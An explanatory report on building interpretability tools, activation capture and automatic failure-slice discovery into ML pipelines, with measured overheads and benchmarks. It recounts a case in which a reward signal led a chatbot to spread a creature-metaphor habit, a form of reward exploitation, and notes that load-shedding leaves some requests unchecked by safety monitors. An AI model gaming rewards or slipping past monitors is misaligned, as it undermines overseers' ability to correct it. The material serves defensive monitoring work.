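# Building interpretability and failure discovery into routine AI development

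## The development pipeline and what interpretability would add

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the model's weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its inputs, internal states or training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this effort back to the small networks of the 1980s and earlier. In much of the early work on modern networks, researchers examined single neurons by hand and reported what they saw.

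Companies run models as products. They retrain them, test each version, release it and monitor it in use, and they automate as much of this cycle, called the pipeline, as they can. Running the pipeline is known as MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, a term that the textbook *ML Operations* dates to around 2018. Engineers routinely run automatic tests on every version of ordinary software. It is still unclear whether interpretability tools can become a similarly routine part of the machine-learning pipeline. That depends partly on what teams already record.

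### From data to monitoring

Engineers first collect and clean the data, then store it in numbered versions so that they can later tell which version produced which model. They log simple facts about each version, such as the number of rows, the share of empty cells in a column, and the smallest and largest values. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) and found that some teams add rules from common knowledge, such as that a user's age must be between 18 and 100.

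Developers of language models also keep the results of ablations, which are small trial runs that differ from a reference run in one choice. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training a 3-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens (word fragments), includes a result whose cause is uncertain. Training on scientific papers does not produce better models and can make small ones worse, even though the papers look like excellent training text. Hugging Face attributes this to the papers' specialised content and narrow academic style. That may well be right, but a drop in scores fits other explanations equally well.

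During training, teams mainly track the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. They plot it for both the training data and held-out data, alongside the gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch of examples pushes the weights to change. According to *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide to fine-tuning language models, a standard dashboard shows little beyond those three curves by default. Teams also save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, in case they need to go back. Hugging Face restarted one run after a trillion tokens. It also describes how a subtle bug in the code that splits the model across processors quietly damaged training.

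Next the team evaluates the model on data that was not used to train it and records a score, usually an average, which can hide failures on particular kinds of cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by putting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall, and most of the pneumothorax X-rays in the data show a drain already in place. On those without a drain, the model did far worse than its overall score suggested. These X-rays come from untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis matters most. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in newer models that combine images and text, where the average hides failures on whole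 diagnoses.

The usual remedy is to score the model separately on slices, which are describable subsets of the data such as women or patients over 65. This works only for attributes that somebody recorded, a limit that *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) stresses. A slice score can also suggest the wrong explanation. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax models perform differently on men and women, but in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), much of the gap came from chest drains. The gap was significant (p < 0.001) on data with the natural share of drains and no longer significant (p > 0.1) once the researchers balanced the data for drains.

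At release, teams compare the candidate with the version already in service. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes practitioners testing for changes in the data before deployment, running A/B tests on live users and building audit trails. A release gate is any check that a version must pass before release, such as a minimum score or a maximum latency (the delay before an answer). Developers of large language models often also publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found.

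After release, teams monitor latency, the rate of empty inputs and especially the mix of predictions, which came up in six of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held. Monitoring helps teams notice drift, a lasting change in the data. Drift matters because the model keeps giving answers, but more of them are wrong. A change in the mix of predictions can signal a problem without identifying its cause. One team expected about 5 per cent of its predictions to be positive, and a practitioner said a jump to 20 per cent would mean that "either something is wrong with our population or something is wrong with the model".

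Someone then has to find the cause. One team in the same study spent two busy weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the code that loaded its data. Looking inside the model would have helped little there. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven groups, and the remedy for them is better records of where data come from. Interpretability is for the remaining cases, in which the data arrive intact and the code runs as written, but the model has still learned something wrong.

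### Error, failure mode, root cause

An error is one bad output. A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs under conditions someone can describe, and a root cause is whatever in the data, the training or the model's internals produces it. People use these terms loosely, but what a team can do about a problem depends on which of the three it has identified. A case from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates the differences.

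In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model had become oddly familiar in tone. A safety researcher who had noticed goblins in a few of the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include them in the check. Each "little goblin" was a harmless error. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

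Goblin mentions became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality setting called "Nerdy". This setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times the rate in other responses. The finding identified a failure mode but did not explain it. The description was also incomplete, because the habit was growing in responses unrelated to the setting too.

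The root cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a scoring system rewards preferred answers. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature version higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited. The evidence suggests that training then spread the habit to other styles. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the answers it was using to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

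Each level of knowledge allows a different repair. Once OpenAI knew the failure mode, it could add an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, not to mention the creatures. After finding the cause, it removed the reward and filtered the training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before the investigation ended.

This case offers some support to both sides of the argument over interpretability. The habit did not show up in the normal records as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. But OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs and rewards, and its account mentions no analysis of the model's activations. Interpretability tools have to improve on that method, or at least speed it up.

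### Two families of tools

The older family of methods explains a prediction in terms of the model's input variables, such as the columns of a data table or the pixels of an image. The best-known are LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes both as popular tools for explaining single predictions.

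LIME builds a simple stand-in for the model around one case, so *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) classes it as a surrogate method. It makes many altered copies of the input, such as X-rays with different patches blanked out, and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits an easily readable model, often a linear one, to those results, giving more weight to copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this simpler model serve as the explanation. If blanking out the chest drain lowers the predicted chance of pneumothorax more than blanking out the lung, the doctor has reason to worry that the original model relies too heavily on the drain.

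SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when it has only the variables in the set $S$, with the others averaged out. The contribution of variable $i$, out of $n$ in all, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the full set of variables. This is the average change in the output when $i$ joins, taken over every order in which the variables could join. Suppose a bank's model puts the average risk of default at 10 per cent. With an applicant's income alone it gives 16, with her missed payments alone 30, and with both 40. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so it gets 8. Missed payments add 20 or 24 and get 22. The two contributions sum to 30, exactly the distance from 10 to 40. With 30 variables there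 are already more than a billion sets $S$, so in practice the software takes shortcuts or samples, and the user trades accuracy for computing time.

In their general forms, neither method needs access to the model's weights, so both can be applied to almost any model. But they explain an output only in terms of the input. That may be enough for a loan decision. A language model may read thousands of words and process them through many layers before it answers, and a score for each word doesn't show what happens in those layers.

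Newer tools examine what happens between a model's input and its output. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input; a model about to write "goblin" has computed thousands of them in each layer. A feature is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A goblin feature, if there is one, would be strongly active whenever folklore creatures come up. Researchers look for directions because single neurons are hard to interpret. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

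A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one property from activations. Given the activations $x$, a typical probe computes $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, a number between 0 and 1, and might flag that a creature metaphor is coming before the word appears. Somebody has to name the property and supply labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points out. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as

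$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j f_j,$$

where the $f_j$ are features from a large dictionary and, for any given input, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. Training penalises both a poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. On the goblin model, an SAE might have turned up one feature for goblins, trolls and raccoons alike, without anyone having asked about creatures.

Finding a feature does not establish that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the presence of information in a network, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish locating a component from intervening on it. Steering is an intervention in which researchers add a multiple of a feature to the activations, or subtract it, and observe the output. If subtracting the goblin feature removed mentions of the creatures but left the nerdy style unchanged, that would be fair evidence that the feature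 helps produce those mentions. An attribution score measures how much something contributed to an output. SHAP values are attributions to input variables, but researchers can also rank training examples by how much each raised the probability of "goblin".

All the activation tools need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations. Developers have this for their own models, but a customer who pays to use a model over the internet usually has black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs.

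### The proposal to make it routine

In 2023 a start-up called Leap Labs announced that it planned to make interpretability, a search for failure modes and what it called knowledge discovery a default part of every AI project. By knowledge discovery it meant extracting scientific findings from models trained on large datasets. It hoped eventually to have a safety-focused system in the pipeline of every leading laboratory. To do this, it planned to build a universal "engine" that would take in a model, ideally with all or a representative part of its training data, and return human-readable explanations of what the model had learned. The company later built *The Discovery Engine* for knowledge discovery.

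Leap Labs' early release was much narrower and accepted only image classifiers. For each class, it generated a prototype, an artificial image that maximizes the model's score for that class, and listed other classes that shared features with it. Users could send the results to the dashboard where they kept their loss curves. The company reasoned, soundly, that test data may not cover every failure mode, whereas a prototype comes from the model itself. Its example was a cancer detector that had learned to look for laboratory markings on the slides instead of the shape of the cells.

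The announcement had rejected settings that people adjust until a result looks sensible, but the documentation told users whose prototypes came out blurry or noisy to change a setting and try again, "a bit like focussing binoculars". This does not invalidate the idea, but a tool that needs a person to adjust its settings is hard to run unattended.

Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) share Leap Labs' wish in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto. They want interpretability planned at the design stage and maintained through deployment and monitoring, with alerts when the pattern of explanations changes.

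The proposal rests on three claims that evidence can test:

- Teams can build these tools into a pipeline, so that the tools run on each new version at a tolerable cost and return something a person or a release gate can act on.
- The work pays, because it uncovers failures, causes or knowledge that cheaper methods miss or find too late.
- Teams will use the tools once they have them, which interviews with practitioners give some reason to doubt.

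The table sets out what the tools would add at each stage if the claims hold.

| Stage | Question | Tool | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which examples taught the model this behaviour? | Attribution to training data | Ranked list of examples |
| Training | What changed inside the model since the last checkpoint? | Model diffing (comparing the internals of two related models) | Features that appeared, grew or vanished |
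| Evaluation | What do the failed cases have in common? | Search for weak slices; SHAP or LIME | Described slices; scores for input variables |
| Release | Does the model pass its tests for the right reasons? | SAE features, then steering | Features active during the tests; change in behaviour without them |
| Monitoring | Is a known problem occurring now, or have the grounds for predictions shifted? | Probes; SHAP values over time | Score for each request; drift alert |

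## Recording activations and explanations as part of the pipeline

SHAP and LIME need little more than a copy of the model and some data to run through it. Probes and SAEs need activations, which a model normally discards after using them. A team that wants to run such tools on every version has to produce this material automatically and store it with a record of which model it came from. Engineers tried this first with small predictive models.

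### Explanations beside the model server

*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) describes an explainable AI (XAI) system designed for mines, paper mills and electronics factories. Engineers enter both the model and its explainer, a program such as SHAP, in a model registry, which is a catalogue of numbered versions. A server then runs the two side by side. In a paper mill, for example, sensors record the vibration of heavy machinery. The model turns the readings into a recommendation, and the explainer lists the variables that contributed most. The system stores this explanation with the model version and data used to produce it.

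Before release, a vibration analyst looks for any variable that contributes far too much, or nothing at all, and reports it to the engineers. After release, the mill's operators accept or reject each recommendation, and their feedback goes into the next round of training. The design also calls for monitoring the explainer, for instance by checking how closely its explanations match the model's predictions.

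In 2023 the partners had built only parts of this. They could store explanations in MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking models, but the feedback component was a prototype that did not yet accept comments on explanations. The electronics factory's version had no automatic retraining, alerts or data monitoring. Faubel and colleagues also note that most of the standard MLOps infrastructure has to exist before the explanation features can work. For example, a team that doesn't version its data can't tell which data an old explanation refers to.

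*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* describes a more complete system for models that predict heart disease. When engineers submit a new version of a model, the pipeline audits it for fairness and stores it in MLflow with its SHAP plots. A release gate blocks the model if the share of patients it flags, its true-positive rate, or its false-positive rate differs between men and women by more than 5 percentage points. After release, the pipeline retrains the model if the data drift too far.

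The first model, trained on data from 303 patients, failed with a gap of 31 points. The researchers gave some training examples more weight, which cut the gap to 4 points and lowered accuracy from 88 to 86 per cent. The fairness audit took 41 seconds and the SHAP step 125 seconds, though another table gives 125 milliseconds for a sample of 300 patients. Either time would be short enough to be practical. Ten clinicians rated the SHAP summary plots 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and LIME's explanations 3.1.

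The evidence that the gate works is weaker than it looks. The paper reports results "in production" that it elsewhere attributes to a 30-day simulation, and it counts a gap of 7 points as compliant when its own limit is 5. The validation set for the first model held about 61 patients, so even with equal numbers of men and women, a single changed prediction would move the gap by about 3 points. The paper also describes SHAP as part of the gate, but all the gate's thresholds concern fairness or drift. A model that relied on the wrong variable would pass as long as it treated men and women alike, and someone would have to read the filed explanations to catch the problem.

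Few teams seem to go even that far. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (Amou Najafabadi, Haug and colleagues, 2026) draws 25 guidelines from 103 blog posts and other web sources by practitioners. Mature automated pipelines come up in 53 of the sources, human approval before release in six and a model registry in four. None of the guidelines concerns explanations. The review dropped advice found in fewer than three sources, so some practitioners may recommend storing explanations, but it isn't standard advice.

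### Why a simple hook fails on a large language model

In PyTorch, the library engineers use to write most language models, a researcher can copy a layer's output by attaching a hook, a function that runs whenever the layer finishes. On a small model this takes a few lines of code. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gives a recipe for saving the last token's activations at layer 16, about halfway through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and includes a file for running the check automatically. But the recipe requires turning off one of the main optimisations in vLLM, an open-source inference server. Inference servers run a model for many requests at once, and nearly everything that makes them fast interferes with hooks.

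Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the difficulties of recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so the account is partly advertising, but it is unusually specific. The company wanted to train an SAE on one layer of the model. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but Goodfire wanted 3 billion for this one, about half of English Wikipedia. It modified SGLang, another open-source inference server, to collect the activations.

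The first obstacle was continuous batching. To keep the GPUs busy, the server packs tokens from unrelated requests into one long list. A hook receives a table with one row per token but nothing to mark where one request ends and the next begins.

A model reads a prompt in a phase called prefill, processing many tokens in parallel, and then writes its answer one token at a time in a phase called decode. To save memory, the server splits long prompts into chunks during prefill, so the activations for one long document arrive in several pieces, which further complicates recording.

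Kimi K2 is also too large for one GPU. Tensor parallelism splits its weights across eight GPUs, which combine their results at fixed points. A hook placed before one of these points records only a fragment of the activations on each GPU, and a hook placed after it records eight identical copies.

With CUDA graphs, the server records the sequence of GPU operations once and replays it for each new batch without involving the CPU. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the replay fixes the operations, the shapes of the data and their addresses in memory. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it doesn't run during the replay.

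Goodfire avoided two of these problems by choosing its task carefully. It captured the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, at a point where the GPUs had already combined their results. It also prepared all the texts in advance, so the model only had to read them, and Goodfire could do without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up text generation.

### From the GPU to the disk

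The remaining problem was to get the activations off the GPU without making the model wait. Goodfire did this in four steps:

1. When the layer finishes, the GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, a block of its own memory that Goodfire reserved in advance. This is quick because the data stay on the GPU, and the model can carry on with the next layer.
2. The server adds a short record to a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue in CPU memory that reuses its slots. The record gives the location of the copy, the tokens it belongs to and a signal that fires once the copy is complete.
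3. A separate "sidecar" thread waits for the signal and moves the activations into pinned memory, a part of CPU memory that the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can transfer data to it quickly.
4. A writer thread sorts the activations by document, compresses them and saves them to disk.

The writer also has to undo the server's packing. Suppose one pass contains the last 1,000 tokens of a 5,000-token document, followed by the first 1,000 tokens of another. Row 200 is token 4,200 of the first document, and row 1,200 is token 200 of the second. The writer calculates these positions from the length of each piece and the number of tokens that earlier passes covered, then labels each activation with a document ID and a position. Mistakes would be easy to miss because an SAE learns from activations alone and would train normally on mislabelled rows. But researchers usually name a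 feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and they would be reading the wrong texts.

After compression, the activations took up about 33 terabytes (TB). Kimi K2's published width is 7,168, so each token produces 7,168 numbers at each layer. At two bytes per number, a common precision, 3 billion tokens take 43 TB uncompressed, so compression saved a little under a quarter. These figures are for one layer. Storing all 61 would take about 2,000 TB even with compression, so a team has to choose which layer to record before it starts.

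Each node, a machine with eight GPUs, processed 14,000 tokens a second. At that rate, ten nodes would process 3 billion tokens in just under six hours, which matches Goodfire's figure. That is about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would take close to a week on the same machines. It also says the job would take over a year at 100 tokens a second, though 3 billion tokens at that rate would take 347 days.

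These numbers imply that each node produced only about 200 megabytes of activations a second before compression, which ordinary hardware can move. The speed came from making sure the GPUs never had to wait for the transfer.

Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's reasoning on coding tasks while the model was still writing. The post does not report how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations, so it is better evidence about capturing activations than about the quality of the features.

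### What the open-source tools cost

Most teams will not modify an inference server themselves, but they can use a growing number of open-source tools, including nnsight, a flexible Python library for inspecting and changing a model's internals. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin released through a UK government account on GitHub, captures and steers the residual stream in models that run across several machines. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) presents DMI-Lib, which works with both vLLM and Hugging Face's standard code. Its developers compare it with vLLM's built-in extraction feature in *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* (ProjectDMX).

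The table gives the measured overheads. Each developer tested its own tool against rivals. The three tests use different baselines, so figures are comparable only within a test.

| Test | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU (*vLLM-Lens*) | vLLM-Lens | About 20% slower than plain vLLM |
| | nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 times slower than vLLM-Lens |
| Seven points in every layer, models of 4 to 14 billion parameters (Yu and colleagues) | DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% overhead on Hugging Face's code |
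| | PyTorch hooks | 34.0–59.8% |
| | nnsight | 54.1–71.2% |
| Reading prompts one at a time, 4-billion-parameter model (ProjectDMX) | DMI-Lib | 14.0% lower throughput |
| | vLLM's own extraction | 20.4% lower throughput |

DMI-Lib's lowest overheads were measured on Hugging Face's code, which the vLLM-Lens developers put at roughly a tenth of vLLM's speed, too slow for a company with many users. On vLLM, Yu and colleagues still found an average overhead of about 6 per cent at moderate load. Their design resembles Goodfire's, with a staging area and a ring buffer, but the copying step is a GPU operation. The server can therefore record it in the CUDA graph with the other operations, and can also capture activations while the model is generating text. The vLLM-Lens developers found that a newer development version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four.

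Overheads stay this low only while the tool records a modest amount of data. When Yu and colleagues recorded 325 points, including the full attention patterns, they produced more data than the link between GPU and CPU could carry, and the overhead rose to between 575 and 726 per cent. Skipping some requests cut it from 692 to 56 per cent in one test. A team can tolerate these gaps when collecting training data for an SAE, but in a safety monitor they would leave some requests unchecked under heavy load.

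Recording can also change what the model computes. Servers often merge several operations into one, and a capture point in the middle splits them, which can change the rounding. Yu and colleagues found that most capture points left the output identical to the last bit. The exceptions were the queries and keys, two intermediate results in the attention calculation, at the 16-bit precision they tested. The differences were small, but a team that captures activations only during testing could evaluate a slightly different computation from the one it releases.

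Attention scores, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, are harder to record because FlashAttention, the fast method that vLLM and SGLang use by default, computes them in small blocks and discards each block immediately, leaving nothing for a hook to copy. Blum and colleagues rewrote that step to save the scores above a chosen threshold. Their system also lets an operator switch each tool on or off for a single request and frees the memory that an idle SAE would occupy. They report negligible overhead across ten tools and four models, again in their own tests.

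*vLLM Hook v1*, by IBM researchers Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), gets the same information by saving the queries and keys and recomputing the attention scores afterwards. In Yu and colleagues' tests of an earlier version of the plugin, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request a second. The new version keeps CUDA graphs on by default. Ko and colleagues describe its overhead as small but give no number. According to IBM's *vLLM Hook* page on GitHub, capturing only the last token is much faster and takes the same time however long the prompt is.

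There is less support for SGLang, for which Yu and colleagues mention only limited built-in extraction. But work on large models is spreading, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) captures activations from several GPUs during the same pass that produces the answer.

### Keeping the tool and the model in step

A probe or an SAE makes sense only with the model that produced its training data. vLLM Hook records part of this link in a configuration file for each use. The published example, for detecting attempts to smuggle instructions into a prompt, names one of IBM's Granite models, lists 41 attention heads by layer and number, and specifies the last token. The model's name matters because head 9 of layer 6, for example, would probably do something else in any other model.

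The file is a good start, but it identifies the model by name. If someone fine-tuned the model and kept the name, nothing in the file would reveal the mismatch. A team that wants to reproduce a result needs to store these things under one version number:

- the exact checkpoint and its numerical precision
- the weights of the probe or SAE, with any threshold for raising an alarm
- the layer, the point within the layer and the token positions
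- the texts and labels that trained the tool
- the version of the inference server, since a tool may work with only one (nnsight supported a single version of vLLM when the vLLM-Lens developers wrote their comparison)

Fine-tuning breaks the link because the same text now produces activations $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. This changes the sum $w\cdot x+b$ in a probe's formula by $w\cdot\delta$. If that change is about the same for every text, the probe raises too many alarms or too few, and the team can correct it by adjusting $b$. If the model has started to represent the property along a different direction, no value of $b$ will help and the team has to train a new probe.

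Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, also shifts the activations. The rounding errors point in many directions and should partly cancel in $w\cdot\delta$, so a probe will often still work, but its classification of cases close to the threshold can change.

The greater danger of using an old SAE after fine-tuning is that a team could miss the changes it most needs to see. The SAE's dictionary contains the features of the old model, so if fine-tuning teaches the model something new, the dictionary may have no entry for it. The new feature then ends up in the reconstruction error, where nobody is likely to look.

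The sensible precaution is to keep a fixed set of labelled texts, rerun the tool on them after every change to the model, and compare a probe's accuracy or an SAE's reconstruction error with the old figure. vLLM-Lens evaluated three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 GPUs. This took a little over one GPU-hour, while Goodfire's method needs about 480 to collect activations for a new SAE. Teams can therefore check probes on every version, but they will probably have to limit how often they train new SAEs, at least for models of this size.

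### Stored activations as personal data

Goodfire worked with texts it had prepared in advance, but a company that saved activations from live traffic would be storing its customers' conversations in another form. Someone who has the model's weights may be able to turn the activations back into text. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations at the first position depend only on the first token. An attacker can run every token in the vocabulary, perhaps a hundred thousand or more, through the model and see which one produces the saved activations. Knowing the first token, the attacker can find the second in the same way, and so on. Rounding and compression make the match less exact, but a company shouldn't count on them for protection.

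Stored activations need the same access controls and deletion dates as the conversations they came from. The labels that Goodfire's writer attaches would help a company find every row from one user when it receives a deletion request. Data already used to train an SAE are harder to remove.

Often a company doesn't need to keep activations. A probe can run inside the server and save only its score, which is a single number instead of the 7,168 in an activation vector. If researchers later want to examine a conversation more closely, they can run the saved text through the model again and recover almost the same activations at any layer, as long as the company has kept the checkpoint that was in use at the time.

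## Finding failures that nobody listed in advance

Suppose a model gets 95 per cent of 10,000 test photographs right, but only 60 per cent of the 200 taken at night. The night photographs make up 2 per cent of the test and account for 80 of the 500 errors. Fixing all 80 would raise the average only to 95.8 per cent. The average can also hide new failures. If an update lowered the night score from 95 to 60 per cent, it would add 70 errors, but the overall score wouldn't change if the update also removed 70 errors from the daytime photographs.

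The model fails on 40 per cent of the night photographs and 4.3 per cent of the rest, so scoring the night photographs separately would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of doing that first. Slice discovery is the automatic search for such groups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) sets two conditions for an error slice: the average loss inside it must exceed the overall average by a chosen margin, and its members must have enough in common for a person to interpret it. The search needs held-out data because a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to study.

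### Searching a table

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presented Slice Finder, a tool for data tables in which any combination of column values can describe a slice, such as "country = Germany and sex = male". It tries single conditions first, and adds a second condition, then a third, only if the slice isn't already bad enough to report. It therefore finds large groups with short descriptions first.

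For each slice $S$, the tool compares the model's average loss $\psi(S)$ with the loss on all the other rows, $S'$, and computes an effect size,

$$\phi=\sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_{S'}^2$ are the variances of the losses in the two groups. A value of 1 means that the groups differ by about one standard deviation. The user sets a minimum, and a t-test checks whether chance could explain the difference. On census records of 30,000 people, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year had an average loss of 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women. The largest slice that the search reported was married people, with 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58.

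Another approach is to train a decision tree, called an error tree, to predict where the model goes wrong. Each branch is then a slice. Slice Finder also includes this method, and Microsoft's open-source Error Analysis tool draws the tree so that engineers can follow the branches with the most errors. Trees are easy to read, but each row falls into only one branch, so a tree can't produce overlapping slices. It can also produce slices too small to be useful. Of the five census slices that Chung and colleagues list for the tree, one has seven members and another has five. These weren't filtered out because Chung and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that every slice was statistically significant.

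### Searching images and text

An X-ray image doesn't come with a data column recording whether the patient has a chest drain. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by turning each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. For ordinary photographs, it uses CLIP, a separate model trained on images with captions, which embeds images and phrases in the same space.

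The next step is to cluster the embeddings. Domino groups examples that look alike and on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. It does this by choosing the clusters $S_j$ that maximise

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ the right answer and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's answer. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the type of mistake and less to appearance.

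To name a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and looks for the closest phrase in a list of thousands. Without the subtraction, it might call every cluster in a bird classifier "bird". Someone then has to confirm the slice by measuring the error rate on new examples that fit it.

The description of a cluster of failures can easily be too broad. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which applies the same steps to language models, has a second language model write the description. That model is given typical failures, along with failures at the edge of the cluster paired with the most similar questions that the tested model got right. If the tested model fails on some date questions and passes others that look nearly the same, the description has to mention the difference.

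Embeddings also tend to mix unrelated properties. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites earlier tools that produced slice descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana". Its own method describes the images before looking for slices. A multimodal model lists attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, then tags every image with them. The method then searches combinations of tags. Adding a tag never makes a slice larger, so once a combination covers fewer than 10 images, the search can skip every longer combination that contains it. This and other shortcuts made the search 510 times faster than a naive one. The method found about 500 error slices in CLIP, the model that other tools rely on for embeddings.

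*FailureScope* (2026) groups 1,253 difficult language tasks by which of 18 models fail on them, and reports that this organises failures better than grouping the tasks by their wording. None of 1,000 randomly shuffled versions of the data clustered as well. The clusters are still loose, with a silhouette score of 0.14 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups. Engineers may also find it hard to act on a group of tasks that share only a record of failures.

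### How many planted failures the tools recover

Researchers test these tools by planting a weakness and checking whether the tool finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case they made a subclass rare in the training data, linked the right answer to an irrelevant cue, or mislabelled part of a class. Their tool, Domino, found 36 per cent of the planted weaknesses, while earlier methods found at most 23 per cent. Domino also ranks possible descriptions of each group of examples where the model fails, and it ranked the group's exact name first in about 35 per cent of the cases where they tested naming.

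Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices, and the paper warns that such tools could give practitioners a false sense of security. On photographs where the model relied on an irrelevant cue, Domino also did worse than a very simple baseline that groups examples by the correct answer and the model's answer.

Later papers report higher scores, usually as precision at 10. For each planted slice, researchers take the discovered slice that matches it best, look at its ten most typical members, and count how many belong to the planted slice. Precision at 10 differs from the share of slices found, so the first row below isn't comparable with the others.

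| Method | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino (2022) | 1,235 planted slices | 36% found | At most 23% for earlier methods |
| CB-SLICE (2026) | Four image datasets with two known slices each | Precision at 10 of 0.78–1.00 | 0.41–0.86 for Domino on the same models |
| GH-ESD (2025) | Expert-defined slices of real object-detection failures | Precision at 10 of 0.73 | 0.63 for the baseline |

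The high scores in the second row come from *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) and depend on an unusual kind of model, called a concept bottleneck model. It first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then bases its answer on them. *CB-SLICE* overwrites one concept at a time to find which ones change the answer most, then clusters the failures by the model's confidence in those concepts. In a model trained to add two handwritten digits, this showed that the model kept reading a 3 on the right as a 2, a failure that nobody had planted.

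This method requires someone to train such a model and label the concepts. The bird dataset came with 112 labels for parts of birds, and the researchers added the background to the list. A failure that no concept on the list describes would probably stay hidden, which limits the method's use for finding failures that nobody listed in advance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, tried to get closer to real use. Their method uses a language model to suggest possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle lying on the ground" for a bicycle detector. A second model scores how well each object fits the suggestion, and the method keeps the suggestion if errors become more frequent as the score rises. For the test, three senior researchers at Apple defined 42 slices from the mistakes of several models, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching examples to them. The team then replaced every prediction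 outside those slices with the right answer. In practice, a tool also has to cope with errors outside the slices, so the reported 0.73 is probably optimistic.

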